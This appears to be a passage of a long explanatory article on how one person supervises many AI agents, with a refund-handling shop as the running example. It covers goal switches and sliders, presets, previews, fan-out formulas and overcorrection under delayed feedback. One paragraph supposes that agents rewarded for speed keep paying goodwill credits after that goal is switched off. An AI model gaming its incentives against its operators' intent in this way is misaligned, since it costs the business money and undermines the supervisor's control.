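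Clare and colleagues used on/off switches to avoid anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little, because a switch shows the supervisor no number. A refund supervisor who sees a ceiling of $200, for instance, might raise it to $250 when the evidence supports $400.

But supervisors can't use switches to set how much more one goal matters than another. At minute 10, the orders ranked tracking first, saving fuel second and destroying targets third, yet turning on all three gave each a weight of 1. The researchers suggest that later designs could let people rate goals as high, medium or low, or rank them. They didn't compare switches with sliders, so the experiment doesn't show whether switches prevented anchoring or whether preventing it was worth the lost precision.

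A planner may also seem to favor some goals even when their weights are equal. Three of the 20 people with adjustable priorities reported this, although they knew the weights were the same. One possible reason is that schedules differ more on some goals than on others. If the available schedules differ greatly in area covered and hardly at all in fuel used, coverage will decide most choices.

For four of the goals, "off" meant a weight of 0.05, which let vehicles with no more valuable task still do something useful, such as tracking a known target. The goal of destroying targets had an "off" weight of zero, because at 0.05 a strike by an idle armed aircraft would still have had a little value, and the planner could have proposed one.

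The shop would face the same choice if it added a switch for goodwill credits, small extra payments to unhappy customers. If "off" means a low weight, the agents will keep giving credits whenever no other goal competes. Even a weight of zero might not stop them. If a credit ends a conversation sooner and the agents earn points for speed, they still have a reason to pay it. When "off" has to mean "never", the switch should also turn on a hard limit that blocks the payment. A similar limit on the simulated missiles would have prevented all three violations.

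### When users' plans score worse

A smaller 2007 study by Forest and colleagues found that the interface people preferred was not the one that scored best. As Clare and colleagues describe it, six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft in advance, taking up to 15 minutes per plan. Some interfaces had sliders for weighting five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged people to maximize target value and minimize time. An interface without adjustable weights produced the best plans on those two measures, but people gave their highest ratings to the interface that offered the most control, and trusted its plans more.

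The participants may have made the plans worse and enjoyed doing it, or they may have been pursuing goals that the score omitted. They said afterwards that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered factors besides value and time. A commander might well prefer a slightly slower mission that loses fewer aircraft. But people can invent reasons for a choice after making it, and these participants had instructions about what mattered.

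Comparing the options on every goal helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the refund supervisor has three possible settings, with these invented weekly results:

- Setting A loses $4,000 to fraud and delays 90 honest customers.
- Setting B loses $4,300 and delays 40.
- Setting C loses $4,500 and delays 60.

If the official score counts only fraud, A is best. A supervisor who picks B pays $300 to spare 50 customers a delay, which may be a sensible trade. But picking C is a mistake if the only goals are reducing fraud and delays, because B is better on both. Engineers call A and B Pareto optimal, meaning no available option is better in one respect without being worse in another.

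The published account of the six-person study doesn't compare the plans this way, so we can't tell from it whether the participants made errors. Even if they didn't, an employer may not want supervisors to set their own risk tolerance. If supervisors keep choosing B, the shop should ask them why, and then either add customer delays to the official score or tell supervisors not to give up money to avoid delays.

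Better information may also improve people's choices. In a thesis on human-guided planning, Thomer (2007), a co-author of the study, reports that an interface designed to help people judge how much to trust the planner affected their trust and, in some cases, the quality of their plans.

### Calling a play instead of setting weights

Miller and colleagues took another approach with Playbook, a system for directing unmanned vehicles. They grouped common tasks into "plays", as in American football, and the operator called a play by choosing a template. For the refund team, a "fraud wave" play might set the ceiling to $100, the suspicion threshold to 0.6 and the referral share to 25% in a single step.

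Plays are easier to test than separate controls. If each of the three setpoints has five possible values, there are 125 combinations, which few organizations would test in full, while a menu of five plays needs only five tests. A play can also group values that only make sense together. However, supervisors can't call a play for a situation the designers didn't foresee. Clare and colleagues argue that Playbook may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions, although they did not compare the two approaches.

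*Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues, 2024) compared adjustable controls with presets. Twenty-three people worked with a robot arm that painted the outline of a heart or a house. In one condition they chose among six preset styles, and in another they could adjust the robot's style continuously while it painted. Eighty-two percent of participants agreed that the continuous controls gave them control, compared with 30% for the presets, and 83% preferred the continuous controls.

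Painting is a favorable case for continuous controls because personal style matters so much in it and no official score ranks the results. The six-person planning study also showed that feeling in control is different from getting a good result. For refunds, a mixed design makes sense, in which the supervisor calls a play and can then adjust its values within tested ranges. Anchoring may even help here by keeping most adjustments close to tested settings.

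### Controlling the outcome or the method

Participants in the vehicle experiment wanted more detailed control than any of the interfaces offered. According to Clare, 53% wrote that they wanted to assign particular vehicles to particular tasks. One free-combination user wrote of the planner, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) gives a reason for caution about granting that wish. In the last of its four experiments, 30 people used four interfaces to plan routes for three simulated robots that had to cross dangerous ground and reach their targets at coordinated times. One interface showed a map on which participants could change a robot's path, while the software adjusted the other robots to keep the timing right. Of the other three, one showed only arrival times, one showed only each plan's exposure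 to danger, and one showed a graph of exposure against arrival time.

People found the map significantly harder to use, and their plans exposed the robots to more danger. A lack of information about danger can't fully explain this, because the interface with only arrival times didn't show it either. That interface automatically used the least dangerous path for each arrival time, while people using the map could choose a worse one. But when the task put some areas off limits, people finished faster with the map.

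Goodrich and colleagues conclude that letting people control qualities such as cost and timing is sometimes better than letting them control the robots' individual behavior. This supports setpoints, with the same caveat as the six-person study. The researchers scored the plans on total danger, but they note that an operator may have good reason to accept more danger, for example if one robot is expendable.

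In another of their experiments, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. When the robot could follow a series of waypoints by itself, people took longer to notice that it had stopped, unless an alarm sounded and an icon flashed. A panel of setpoints also lets people turn to other work, so it needs an alert for stuck agents.

In one study, 23 people each controlled three robots. The researchers expected them to guide each robot to its own goal in turn. When the work became too much, people instead spread the robots out and sent whichever was closest, and they did better than the researchers had predicted. A control panel designed for only one way of working would make this kind of adaptation harder.

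The third had 11 people direct three robots that chased three opponents, and interrupted them with a game of Tetris. Participants could order the whole team to move to a place. In one version, the robots stopped when they arrived, and very few people used the command. More people used it when the robots automatically found something to do next. Refund agents likewise need a sensible default for when a temporary instruction ends, such as returning to the previous ceiling.

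### Choosing the number and scale of controls

None of these experiments varied only the number of controls, so they don't show what number is best. The vehicle planner and the six-person study each used five adjustable factors. Clare and colleagues matched theirs to the measures they used to judge the mission, which also made it fairly easy to translate an order into a setting. The shop can check its controls against the instructions its supervisor receives. If managers often say "pay loyal customers faster" and no control affects that, one is missing. If two controls always move together, or calibration shows that they have the same effect, the shop can remove one.

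The scale should suit the kind of quantity. A ceiling works best in dollars and a referral share in percent, since those units have a meaning outside the software. Relative priorities need a different scale, because giving more weight to one gives less to the others. *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface* (Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016) describes linked sliders that let an operator tell a robot how much weight to give to traveling "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". The three values always add up to 100. If they start at 33, 33 and 34, moving the third to 60 reduces the others to 20 each. Linking the sliders makes the trade-off visible, but it would be wrong for the refund ceiling and the suspicion threshold, which the supervisor can change independently.

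Whatever the scale, moving a control further should keep changing the behavior in the same direction. Sheidlower and colleagues built this requirement into their robot's training. Without it, a supervisor who wants slightly more caution may get less, and can't find the right value by making small adjustments.

### Previewing the effect

A preview shows what a new setting would do before it takes effect. The vehicle operators saw the current schedule beside the planner's proposal, and could ask what would happen if they added a task. Designs based on the robot's three adverbs immediately highlight the resulting path on a map. In one of them, the operator mixes colors that stand for the adverbs, as on a painter's palette. In *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2017) tested these designs with 24 people and concluded that people could express their intentions without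 an unacceptable workload. The software offers only Pareto-optimal paths, so operators can't pick the equivalent of setting C.

Shaikh and colleagues point out that sliders let people discover options as they move from one value to another, but each movement replaces the last result. The palette keeps earlier mixtures on the screen for comparison. A slider with a short list of saved settings would allow both discovery and comparison.

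Software can preview a new suspicion threshold by applying it to last week's refund claims. The supervisor would then see, before anyone was affected, that a threshold of 0.6 sharply increases the number of first-time customers whose claims are held. Previewing a written instruction takes longer because the agents have to decide a sample of old claims again. Neither preview can show how fraudsters will respond to the new setting, because both use past claims.

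A preview can also show the supervisor options they haven't considered. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference* (2025) describes software that lets people set soft and hard bounds on competing goals, then looks for valuable options they may have overlooked. If the refund supervisor asks to delay no more than 2% of honest customers, such a tool could show that delaying 2.1% would catch twice as much fraud.

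### Combinations to forbid

Some combinations of settings can't work, such as a refund ceiling that sends more cases to people than the referral share allows. The panel can detect these conflicts from recent claims and prompt the supervisor to choose which setting to change.

Some combinations of settings are possible but dangerous. A payment ceiling of $450, a suspicion threshold of 0.9 and a referral share of 2% could each be reasonable alone, but together they would let agents make large payments with few holds and almost no human review. A designer can't find all such combinations by checking one control at a time. Sheidlower and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot to handle changes to separate speed and posture controls, and it still crashed in about 6% of cases across many combined settings.

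The single-choice interface shows the cost of forbidding too much, since its users had to switch constantly to get what they wanted. The shop should block only settings that are impossible or clearly unsafe, and ask for a second person's agreement on unusual ones. For its controls, that could mean:

| Control | Scale | Preview | Block or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund ceiling | $50 to $450, in steps of $50 | Last week's claims that would have gone to a person | Block a ceiling that makes the referral share impossible |
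| Suspicion threshold | 0.5 to 0.9, the tested range | False and honest claims held, with first-time customers shown separately | Require a second person for a threshold above 0.8 with a ceiling above $300 |
| Referral share | 2% to 25% | Hours of review needed each day | Block a share that needs more hours than the staff have |
| Higher ceiling for flood victims | On or off | Number of customers covered and likely cost | Block "on" until someone supplies a list of postcodes |

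## Working out how many agents one person can supervise

Every control takes time to use, so the supervisor's time limits how many agents one person can supervise. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out and estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can leave an agent alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore acceptable performance.

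### The formula

Suppose a refund agent works acceptably for 30 minutes on its own and then needs 2 minutes of the supervisor's attention, perhaps to learn the policy for an unfamiliar product. While it works alone, the supervisor has time to help 30/2 = 15 other agents. Counting the first agent as well, that makes 16. If NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time,

fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = (NT + IT)/IT.

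Each agent takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the supervisor's time, here 2/32 or one-sixteenth. When agents differ, the total load is the sum of their shares. If one of the sixteen handles a new product line and can work alone for only 10 minutes, its share rises to 2/12, and the team needs about 110% of the supervisor's time.

With twenty identical agents, a full round of visits takes 40 minutes. Each agent works well for 30 of them, gets attention for 2 and performs below the acceptable level for the other 8. This team is larger than the fan-out and still functions, but its agents perform poorly for a fifth of the time.

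### Measuring neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), studied people directing simulated robots through a maze. They first tried to measure neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before arriving or getting stuck. The times were too long, because people often redirected robots before the robots reached an obstacle and gave short, easy goals to robots they didn't trust.

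They switched to activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command before it stops or receives another. If a robot keeps working during the interaction, its activity time is NT + IT, and dividing that by IT gives the formula above. If a refund agent pauses during the interaction, its activity time is only 30 minutes and the ratio is 15. The supervisor can still look after 16 agents, but one of them is always paused.

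To measure fan-out, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. Interaction happens mostly in a person's head, so they calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by fan-out instead of measuring it directly.

In the first test, eight people raced to find targets, with cash prizes for the fastest. They used three types of robot with identical controls. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off, and the most capable planned a route around nearby obstacles. Average fan-out was 1.46 for the simplest robots and 5.11 for the planners, whose activity time was 3.3 times as long. The calculated interaction time did not differ significantly between the types, which fits the formula, since the controls were the same. Fan-out for the planners rose to 9.09 in a maze with fewer obstacles and fell to 3.97 on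 a small display that forced people to scroll. Fan-out therefore depends on the task and the controls as well as the agent.

Interaction time rises somewhat, though, as a person supervises more robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command, and more robots mean more to choose from and more to recall. When they slowed the bouncing robots down, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, and the calculated interaction time rose by more than a third. An estimate based on supervising one refund agent is therefore likely to be too optimistic for someone supervising twenty.

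In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured how a robot's performance falls during neglect and recovers during interaction. Forty students guided simulated robots but had to leave each one alone for a set time of 5 to 60 seconds while they did arithmetic or guided another robot. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that were steered by joystick or needed a new instruction at each junction had stopped or nearly stopped making progress.

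The designer picks a minimum level of performance and reads both times from these curves, so a neglect time means little unless that minimum is stated. A company that accepts 95% correct decisions might be able to leave an agent alone for 30 minutes, while one that insists on 99% might have to return after 5 minutes, which would cut fan-out from 16 to 3.5.

Crandall and colleagues also tested whether such measurements predict how a team performs. They used data from 13 people to predict how quickly 24 others would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes but far too pessimistic for the less capable robots in complex ones. The model assumed that robots couldn't do each other's jobs, but overloaded people sent whichever robot was closest, as Goodrich and colleagues also describe. The model still ranked the teams almost correctly.

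### Time that agents spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor attends to an agent as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each refund agent waits 4 minutes before the supervisor starts helping it, fan-out drops from 16 to 30/(2 + 4) + 1 = 6.

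Agents wait for two main reasons. They may have to queue because the supervisor is busy with another agent, or the supervisor may have lost situation awareness and not know that they need help. For example, an agent that has started to misread a new returns policy might keep refusing valid claims while the supervisor sees nothing unusual on the screen.

Cummings and Mitchell measured both delays with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft in two 30-minute missions. Problems that nobody had noticed accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one. The rest was queueing and the time operators took to work out and enter a solution.

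Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out in the harder mission by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's software. The drop was 36% with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. That version most resembles supervision by setpoints, and operators still overlooked aircraft that needed their attention.

Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the differences are uncertain. Still, a refund supervisor could become similarly absorbed in previewing new thresholds.

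Queueing and unnoticed problems reduce capacity differently. While one agent waits in a queue, the supervisor is helping another, and the formula already counts that time as interaction. Queues also shrink when there are fewer agents, so a 4-minute wait measured with twenty agents would be shorter with six. By contrast, Cummings and Mitchell counted a delay as lost awareness only when the operator was doing nothing else, so that time was lost. A fan-out of 6 is reasonable if most of the 4 minutes come from unnoticed problems, but too low if most come from queueing.

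Unnoticed problems may be worse with refund agents than with robots. A robot in a maze often stops when it needs help, and a person can see that it has stopped. But a refund agent can keep paying and refusing claims at its usual speed after its decisions have become unreliable.

### What setpoints change

Setpoints should lengthen neglect time, because an agent with a clear ceiling and threshold can settle more cases without help. But they may also lengthen interaction time. A supervisor who checks an agent every half hour remembers most of what it was doing. After two hours away, the supervisor may have to read dozens of decisions to find out when a problem began and what caused it.

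The following invented figures show how these effects combine:

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent checks, no waiting | 30 min | 2 min | 0 | 16 |
| Frequent checks, with waiting | 30 min | 2 min | 4 min | 6 |
| Setpoints, good records | 120 min | 4 min | 0 | 31 |
| Setpoints, poor records | 120 min | 10 min | 0 | 13 |
| Setpoints, poor records, problems noticed late | 120 min | 10 min | 20 min | 5 |

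Quadrupling neglect time increases fan-out here only if interaction time stays below 8 minutes. A short log of each agent's unusual decisions could therefore help as much as a better agent would.

A shared setpoint also saves work in a way the formula doesn't include. Changing the suspicion threshold takes the supervisor as long for twenty agents as for one, so a 10-minute change would take half a minute per agent across twenty agents. For problems that a shared setpoint can fix, the workload depends on the number of separate problems and hardly at all on the number of agents.

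### When twenty agents share one mistake

All twenty agents share one suspicion threshold, so if the supervisor sets it wrongly, they also all go wrong together. The fan-out formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each agent needs help at its own time and for its own reasons.

Suppose an agent with a wrong threshold costs the shop $100 a day. Staff could set a separate threshold for each of the twenty agents, and each threshold would have a 5% chance of being wrong on a given day. Alternatively, all twenty could share one threshold with the same chance of being wrong.

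| | Separate thresholds | One shared threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | 20 × 0.05 × $100 = $100 | 0.05 × $2,000 = $100 |
| Chance of losing $500 or more in a day | 0.26% | 5% |
| Chance of losing the full $2,000 in a day | Practically zero | 5% |

The expected loss is the same, but the shared threshold concentrates it on rare, expensive days. A shop that can absorb a $2,000 loss might not mind.

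The expected loss also rises if shared mistakes take longer to find, which is likely when the supervisor looks for mistakes by comparing agents. An agent that holds 15% of its claims stands out if the others hold 5%, but not if all twenty hold 15%. Suppose the supervisor corrects a single faulty agent after one day but discovers a shared mistake only after ten. The expected loss from mistakes that begin on a given day is then $100 with separate thresholds and 0.05 × 20 × $100 × 10 = $1,000 with a shared one.

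A shared mistake can also make many agents need help at once. If one person spends 2 minutes on each agent, the last of twenty would wait 38 minutes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of such systems. Correcting the shared threshold fixes all the agents' future decisions in one step, but staff still have to find and repair the wrong decisions already made.

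The shop can limit the damage by trying a new threshold on two agents first. If the threshold is wrong and nobody notices for ten days, the shop loses $2,000 instead of $20,000. The other eighteen agents also provide a comparison. But two agents decide only 200 claims a day, so evidence builds up more slowly and a good change takes longer to reach the rest of the team.

Giving every agent its own settings wouldn't make their errors fully independent, because agents that run on the same language model may misread an instruction in the same way.

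### Working below full load

At a fan-out of 16, the supervisor is busy every minute, and a single problem that takes longer than usual makes other agents wait. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the refund supervisor in the basic example should have about 11 agents. With setpoints and good records, 20 agents would take about 65% of the supervisor's time. Reviewing the team's 200 daily referrals at 33 seconds each would raise the total to about 88%, so the shop should give most of the referrals to other staff.

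Researchers disagree about whether fan-out is a maximum. Cummings and Mitchell regard the basic formula as an upper limit for a system without delays. In *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan (2007) simulated robots surveying an area and found that the largest manageable team was always at least as large as the formula predicted. They note that fan-out describes an ideal average case, whereas real tasks vary in length and frequency. They also found that the maximum depends on the order in which the person helps the robots, and their method gave priority to tasks that would let robots resume work sooner. The disagreement is partly about what the estimate should include, since good scheduling can raise capacity above the average figure and unnoticed problems can push it far below.

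*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes an experiment that shows how hard it is to predict how many robots one person can supervise. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze before it "blew up" after eight minutes. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then leveled off. But people left more robots behind with teams of six or eight than with teams of two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a lost robot mattered.

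None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried gave this answer consistently. The basic formula predicted a higher fan-out when its measurements came from larger teams. People with few robots had time to spare and interrupted them early, which made neglect time look short. Adding waiting time made the predictions steadier but too low. People also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew.

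The shop should therefore measure neglect time with a team close to the size it plans to use. It could also give the supervisor 8, 12, 16 and 20 agents in different weeks and find the team size at which the number of correct decisions stops rising. Olsen and Wood considered this kind of test the most direct but too expensive for their experiments. A shop that already runs the agents could do it more cheaply.

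Some evidence suggests that people do better well below full load. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search for simulated explosives with robots, alone or in pairs. In the harder task, people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and felt 27% less time pressure than people working alone. They each used over a third fewer robots. However, each person found fewer explosives on average, partly because the pairs were running out of useful work, so the experiment is better evidence that using fewer robots lightens the workload than that it increases output.

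The researchers then ran a simulation in which an operator could use spare time to improve robots already performing acceptably. The team's total performance peaked when about half the operator's capacity was free. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that a robot's performance rises steadily while the operator interacts with it and falls steadily while it is neglected. The argument still applies to refunds, because a supervisor who isn't rushing from one failing agent to the next has time to improve the acceptable ones.

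### Developers supervising coding agents

Studies of software developers in 2026 give more recent evidence, although they don't measure fan-out in the same way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. 101 of the 203 gave both answers.

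The answers are compatible, since agents can reduce total work while making the remaining work harder. The activities most often rated very demanding were reviewing code the developer hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was right (57%). All of these involve reconstructing what an agent did, and setpoints may add that work to interaction time. The survey relied on developers' own accounts and included only current users, so people who had given up on agents couldn't report why.

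Wu and colleagues also found that how much autonomy agents were given varied much more between developers than between types of work. If refund supervisors differ as much, one person's neglect time would be a poor guide to another's. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards to make up for it.

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers experienced at running several coding agents at once. The developers typically ran three at a time. One delegated small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions, which suggests that the number depends heavily on the task. The developers described the same delays that Cummings and Mitchell had measured, such as when an agent stopped to ask a question and the developer didn't notice for some time.

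Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run together, summarizes each agent's work and highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen other developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, had up to 20 minutes for each of two small projects, one with the tool and one without.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
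| Tasks completed out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, from 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |

Developers completed tasks 63% faster with the tool, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The dashboard helped them notice which agent needed them and recall what it was doing, but deciding whether the agent's work was right and how to correct it was apparently as hard as before. The experiment left out code review and merging, so it probably overstates how many agents a developer could supervise through to finished work. A refund dashboard might similarly let one supervisor keep track of more agents without making the agents' decisions easier to judge.

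### Too little to do

Giving a supervisor too little to do also causes problems. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can lose situation awareness through boredom and complacency as well as overload. If the refund agents run smoothly for weeks, the supervisor may stop looking closely at their decisions. In Crandall and Cummings's study, people with few robots interfered when they had spare time. A bored refund supervisor might likewise keep adjusting thresholds when waiting for results would be better.

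Supervisors can also lose skill. Wu and colleagues cite a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that the less often an automatic system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures. A supervisor who hasn't decided a refund claim in six months may struggle to recognize a bad decision, and the cases that still need a person are likely to be the hardest. The robot experiments can't show how quickly skill fades, because they lasted only hours.

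The shop can use some of the supervisor's spare time for practice, for example by having the supervisor decide ten ordinary claims a day without seeing the agents' decisions, and then compare the answers. At three minutes a claim, this takes half an hour. If the shop picks the claims at random, the practice would also help to expose a mistake that all twenty agents share, because it compares the agents with an independent judgment instead of with one another.

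## Timing changes when feedback arrives late

When feedback arrives late, agents may repeat a mistake hundreds of times before a supervisor learns of it. A supervisor who keeps adjusting a setpoint before the effect of the first adjustment shows up in the data can also overcorrect, sometimes doing more harm than the original mistake.

### Four delays

The latency of the outer loop has four parts. The durations below are invented.

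| Delay | Refund example | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Until someone can measure the result | Customers whose claims are on hold take time to complain | 2 days |
| Until the supervisor notices | The complaint report is ready at 6 a.m., and the supervisor reads it at 10 | 4 hours |
| Until the new setpoint reaches the agents | Agents load their settings once an hour | Up to 1 hour |
| Until behavior settles | Agents finish the claims they have already opened, and the software that controls the referral share finds a new cutoff | 1 to 2 days |

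The delays add up, so a change made this morning may not show its full effect for four days. An alert can shorten the second delay, and agents that read the setpoint before every claim almost eliminate the third. The first is harder to shorten because it depends on customers and parcels. Faster measurements are also often less relevant. The shop can count held claims within minutes, but that count doesn't show how many of the customers were honest.

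### Why distant machines got their own loops

Engineers met this problem in the 1960s, when they planned to operate mechanical hands on the Moon from Earth. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go there and back. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, inserted a delay between an operator's controls and a remote hand. Most operators spontaneously began to "move and wait". They made a small movement, stopped until they could see its result, then made the next.

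This works, but the waiting adds up. A job with twenty waits takes 52 seconds longer on the Moon than in the next room. On Mars, where a signal's round trip can take 40 minutes, the same job can take more than 13 hours longer.

In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed letting the remote machine make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. The machine senses and corrects without waiting for the radio signal, so only the instructions arrive late. Sheridan adds in a later history of the field, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, that the arrangement also helps when there is no transmission delay, because a machine sometimes has to react faster than a distant person can, for example to avoid dropping an object.

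*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), an early test, found mixed benefits. Operators used a pair of simulated fingers to put a block in a hole. They could steer the fingers directly or call on three automatic routines for the delicate parts, such as grasping the block. The routines did more to make the task less demanding to watch than to speed it up, and they took more training to use. Operators also tended to want a picture while a routine ran, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they intended.

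The refund agents' decisions don't wait for the supervisor's reports either, but late data limit how quickly the supervisor can safely change the targets.

### How late data cause overcorrection

Someone adjusting a shower often turns the tap too far, because the hot water takes a few seconds to travel through the pipe. *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations* uses this example to explain that large corrections fail because the temperature at the shower head doesn't describe the whole system, which includes the water still in the pipe.

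Suppose the refund supervisor is willing to accept 40 complaints a day about delayed refunds, and the shop is getting 50. The supervisor can raise the suspicion threshold so that the agents hold fewer claims. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the complaint data are two days old and that a new threshold works immediately. If x(t) is the number of daily complaints above the target, τ is the age of the data and K is the strength of the supervisor's response, then

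dx/dt = −K x(t − τ).

With K = 0.5 per day, a supervisor who sees ten excess complaints raises the threshold fast enough to remove five per day. After two days the excess is gone, but the supervisor is only now seeing the figures from the day the corrections began, which show an excess of ten, so the supervisor keeps raising the threshold for another two days.

The table shows the number of complaints above or below the target for three values of K, assuming the excess had been steady at ten before the first correction.

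| Day | K = 0.15 | K = 0.5 | K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| 2 | +7.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| 4 | +4.5 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| 6 | +2.8 | −1.7 | +16.7 |
| 8 | +1.7 | +2.1 | +10.0 |
| 10 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −26.0 |
| 12 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −7.8 |
| 14 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +38.6 |

Too few complaints is also a problem, because it means the threshold is so high that agents are paying more false claims. With K = 1, the swings grow until the threshold reaches the ends of its permitted range. The supervisor then alternates between far too strict and far too lenient, even though it responds sensibly each day to the latest report.

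The outcome depends on the product Kτ:

- If Kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the error dies out without overshooting. With K = 0.15, Kτ is 0.3.
- If Kτ is between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the error swings back and forth but dies out. With K = 0.5, Kτ is 1.
- If Kτ is above π/2, the swings grow. With K = 1, Kτ is 2.

*Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (Ohira and Ohira, 2022) gives both limits. For the first, if the error shrinks smoothly as e^(−st), the equation becomes K = s e^(−sτ). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/(eτ), at s = 1/τ, so smooth decay is impossible if Kτ is above 1/e. For the second, an error that swings steadily as cos(ωt) satisfies the equation when ω = K and ωτ = π/2, so Kτ = π/2. Each full swing then lasts 4τ, or eight days in this example. A supervisor who sees complaints rise and fall in a regular cycle about four times as long as the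 reporting delay should suspect their own adjustments before looking for a cause among the customers.

The limits become much stricter as data get older. With complaint data two days old, K can be as high as 0.18 per day without causing overshoot. Evidence from return parcels takes ten days to arrive, which lowers the maximum to 0.037. At that delay, the cautious K of 0.15 would give a Kτ of 1.5, so close to the second limit that the swings would take months to fade.

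K can also be higher than the supervisor realizes. If two supervisors each respond to the same report with K = 0.5, their combined K is 1, and a swing that would have faded grows instead. K also depends on how strongly the agents react to a change. In the invented calibration test, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 added 30 held claims, while lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 added 130. A supervisor who always moves the threshold by the same amount therefore responds about four times as strongly in the second range.

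Real delays also vary, since some customers complain within an hour and others after a week. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) discusses exponentially distributed delays, where many are short and a few are long. K times the average delay must then be at most 0.25 instead of 0.37 to avoid overshooting. With an average delay of two days, this lowers the highest safe K from 0.18 to 0.125.

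### Correcting once and waiting

The equation describes someone who adjusts continuously. A supervisor can instead make one change and wait until its effect is visible, as Ferrell's operators did. If calibration suggests that raising the threshold by 0.02 would remove ten complaints a day, the supervisor can make that change once and leave the threshold there. This fixes the problem much sooner than continuous adjustment with K = 0.15, which takes ten days to remove 90% of the excess.

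The estimate may be wrong. If the true effect is twice the estimate, correcting an excess of ten produces a shortfall of ten, the next correction restores the excess, and the process never settles. If the true effect is more than twice the estimate, the errors grow. Correcting only half the error each time is safer, because the process still settles as long as the true effect is less than four times the estimate.

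The supervisor also needs enough data to see whether a change worked. If complaints arrive independently at an average of 40 a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6, so a day with 50 complaints could easily happen by chance. Averaging over four days halves the standard deviation but makes the data older on average.

### How much faster the inner loop should be

The equation left out the fourth delay, the time behavior takes to settle. Chemical plant designers face this delay constantly because they often build controllers in layers, where each layer determines the setpoints for the faster one below it. If the upper layer changes a setpoint before the lower layer has reached the previous one, the two can work against each other.

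*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that the lower layer should be at least four times as fast as the upper one, and preferably ten times, as measured by their time constants. For a simple system that approaches a new value gradually, the time constant is how long it takes to cover 63% of the distance. After four time constants it has covered 98%, so it has practically settled. When the ratio is three or less, the layers begin to interact and their swings can reinforce each other.

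A short calculation also leads to the number four. If T₁ is the time constant of the upper layer and T₂ that of the lower one, and both respond in this simple way, the solutions of

T₁T₂s² + T₁s + 1 = 0

determine how the combined system moves. It avoids oscillation only if both solutions are real numbers, which requires T₁ ≥ 4T₂. This is the same condition as Haskovec's limit of 0.25, because a lower layer that responds gradually has the same effect as delays that follow an exponential distribution.

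Skogestad prefers a ratio of ten because processes change. If the lower layer becomes slower or the upper layer's corrections become stronger than planned, a ratio of four can drop low enough to cause problems.

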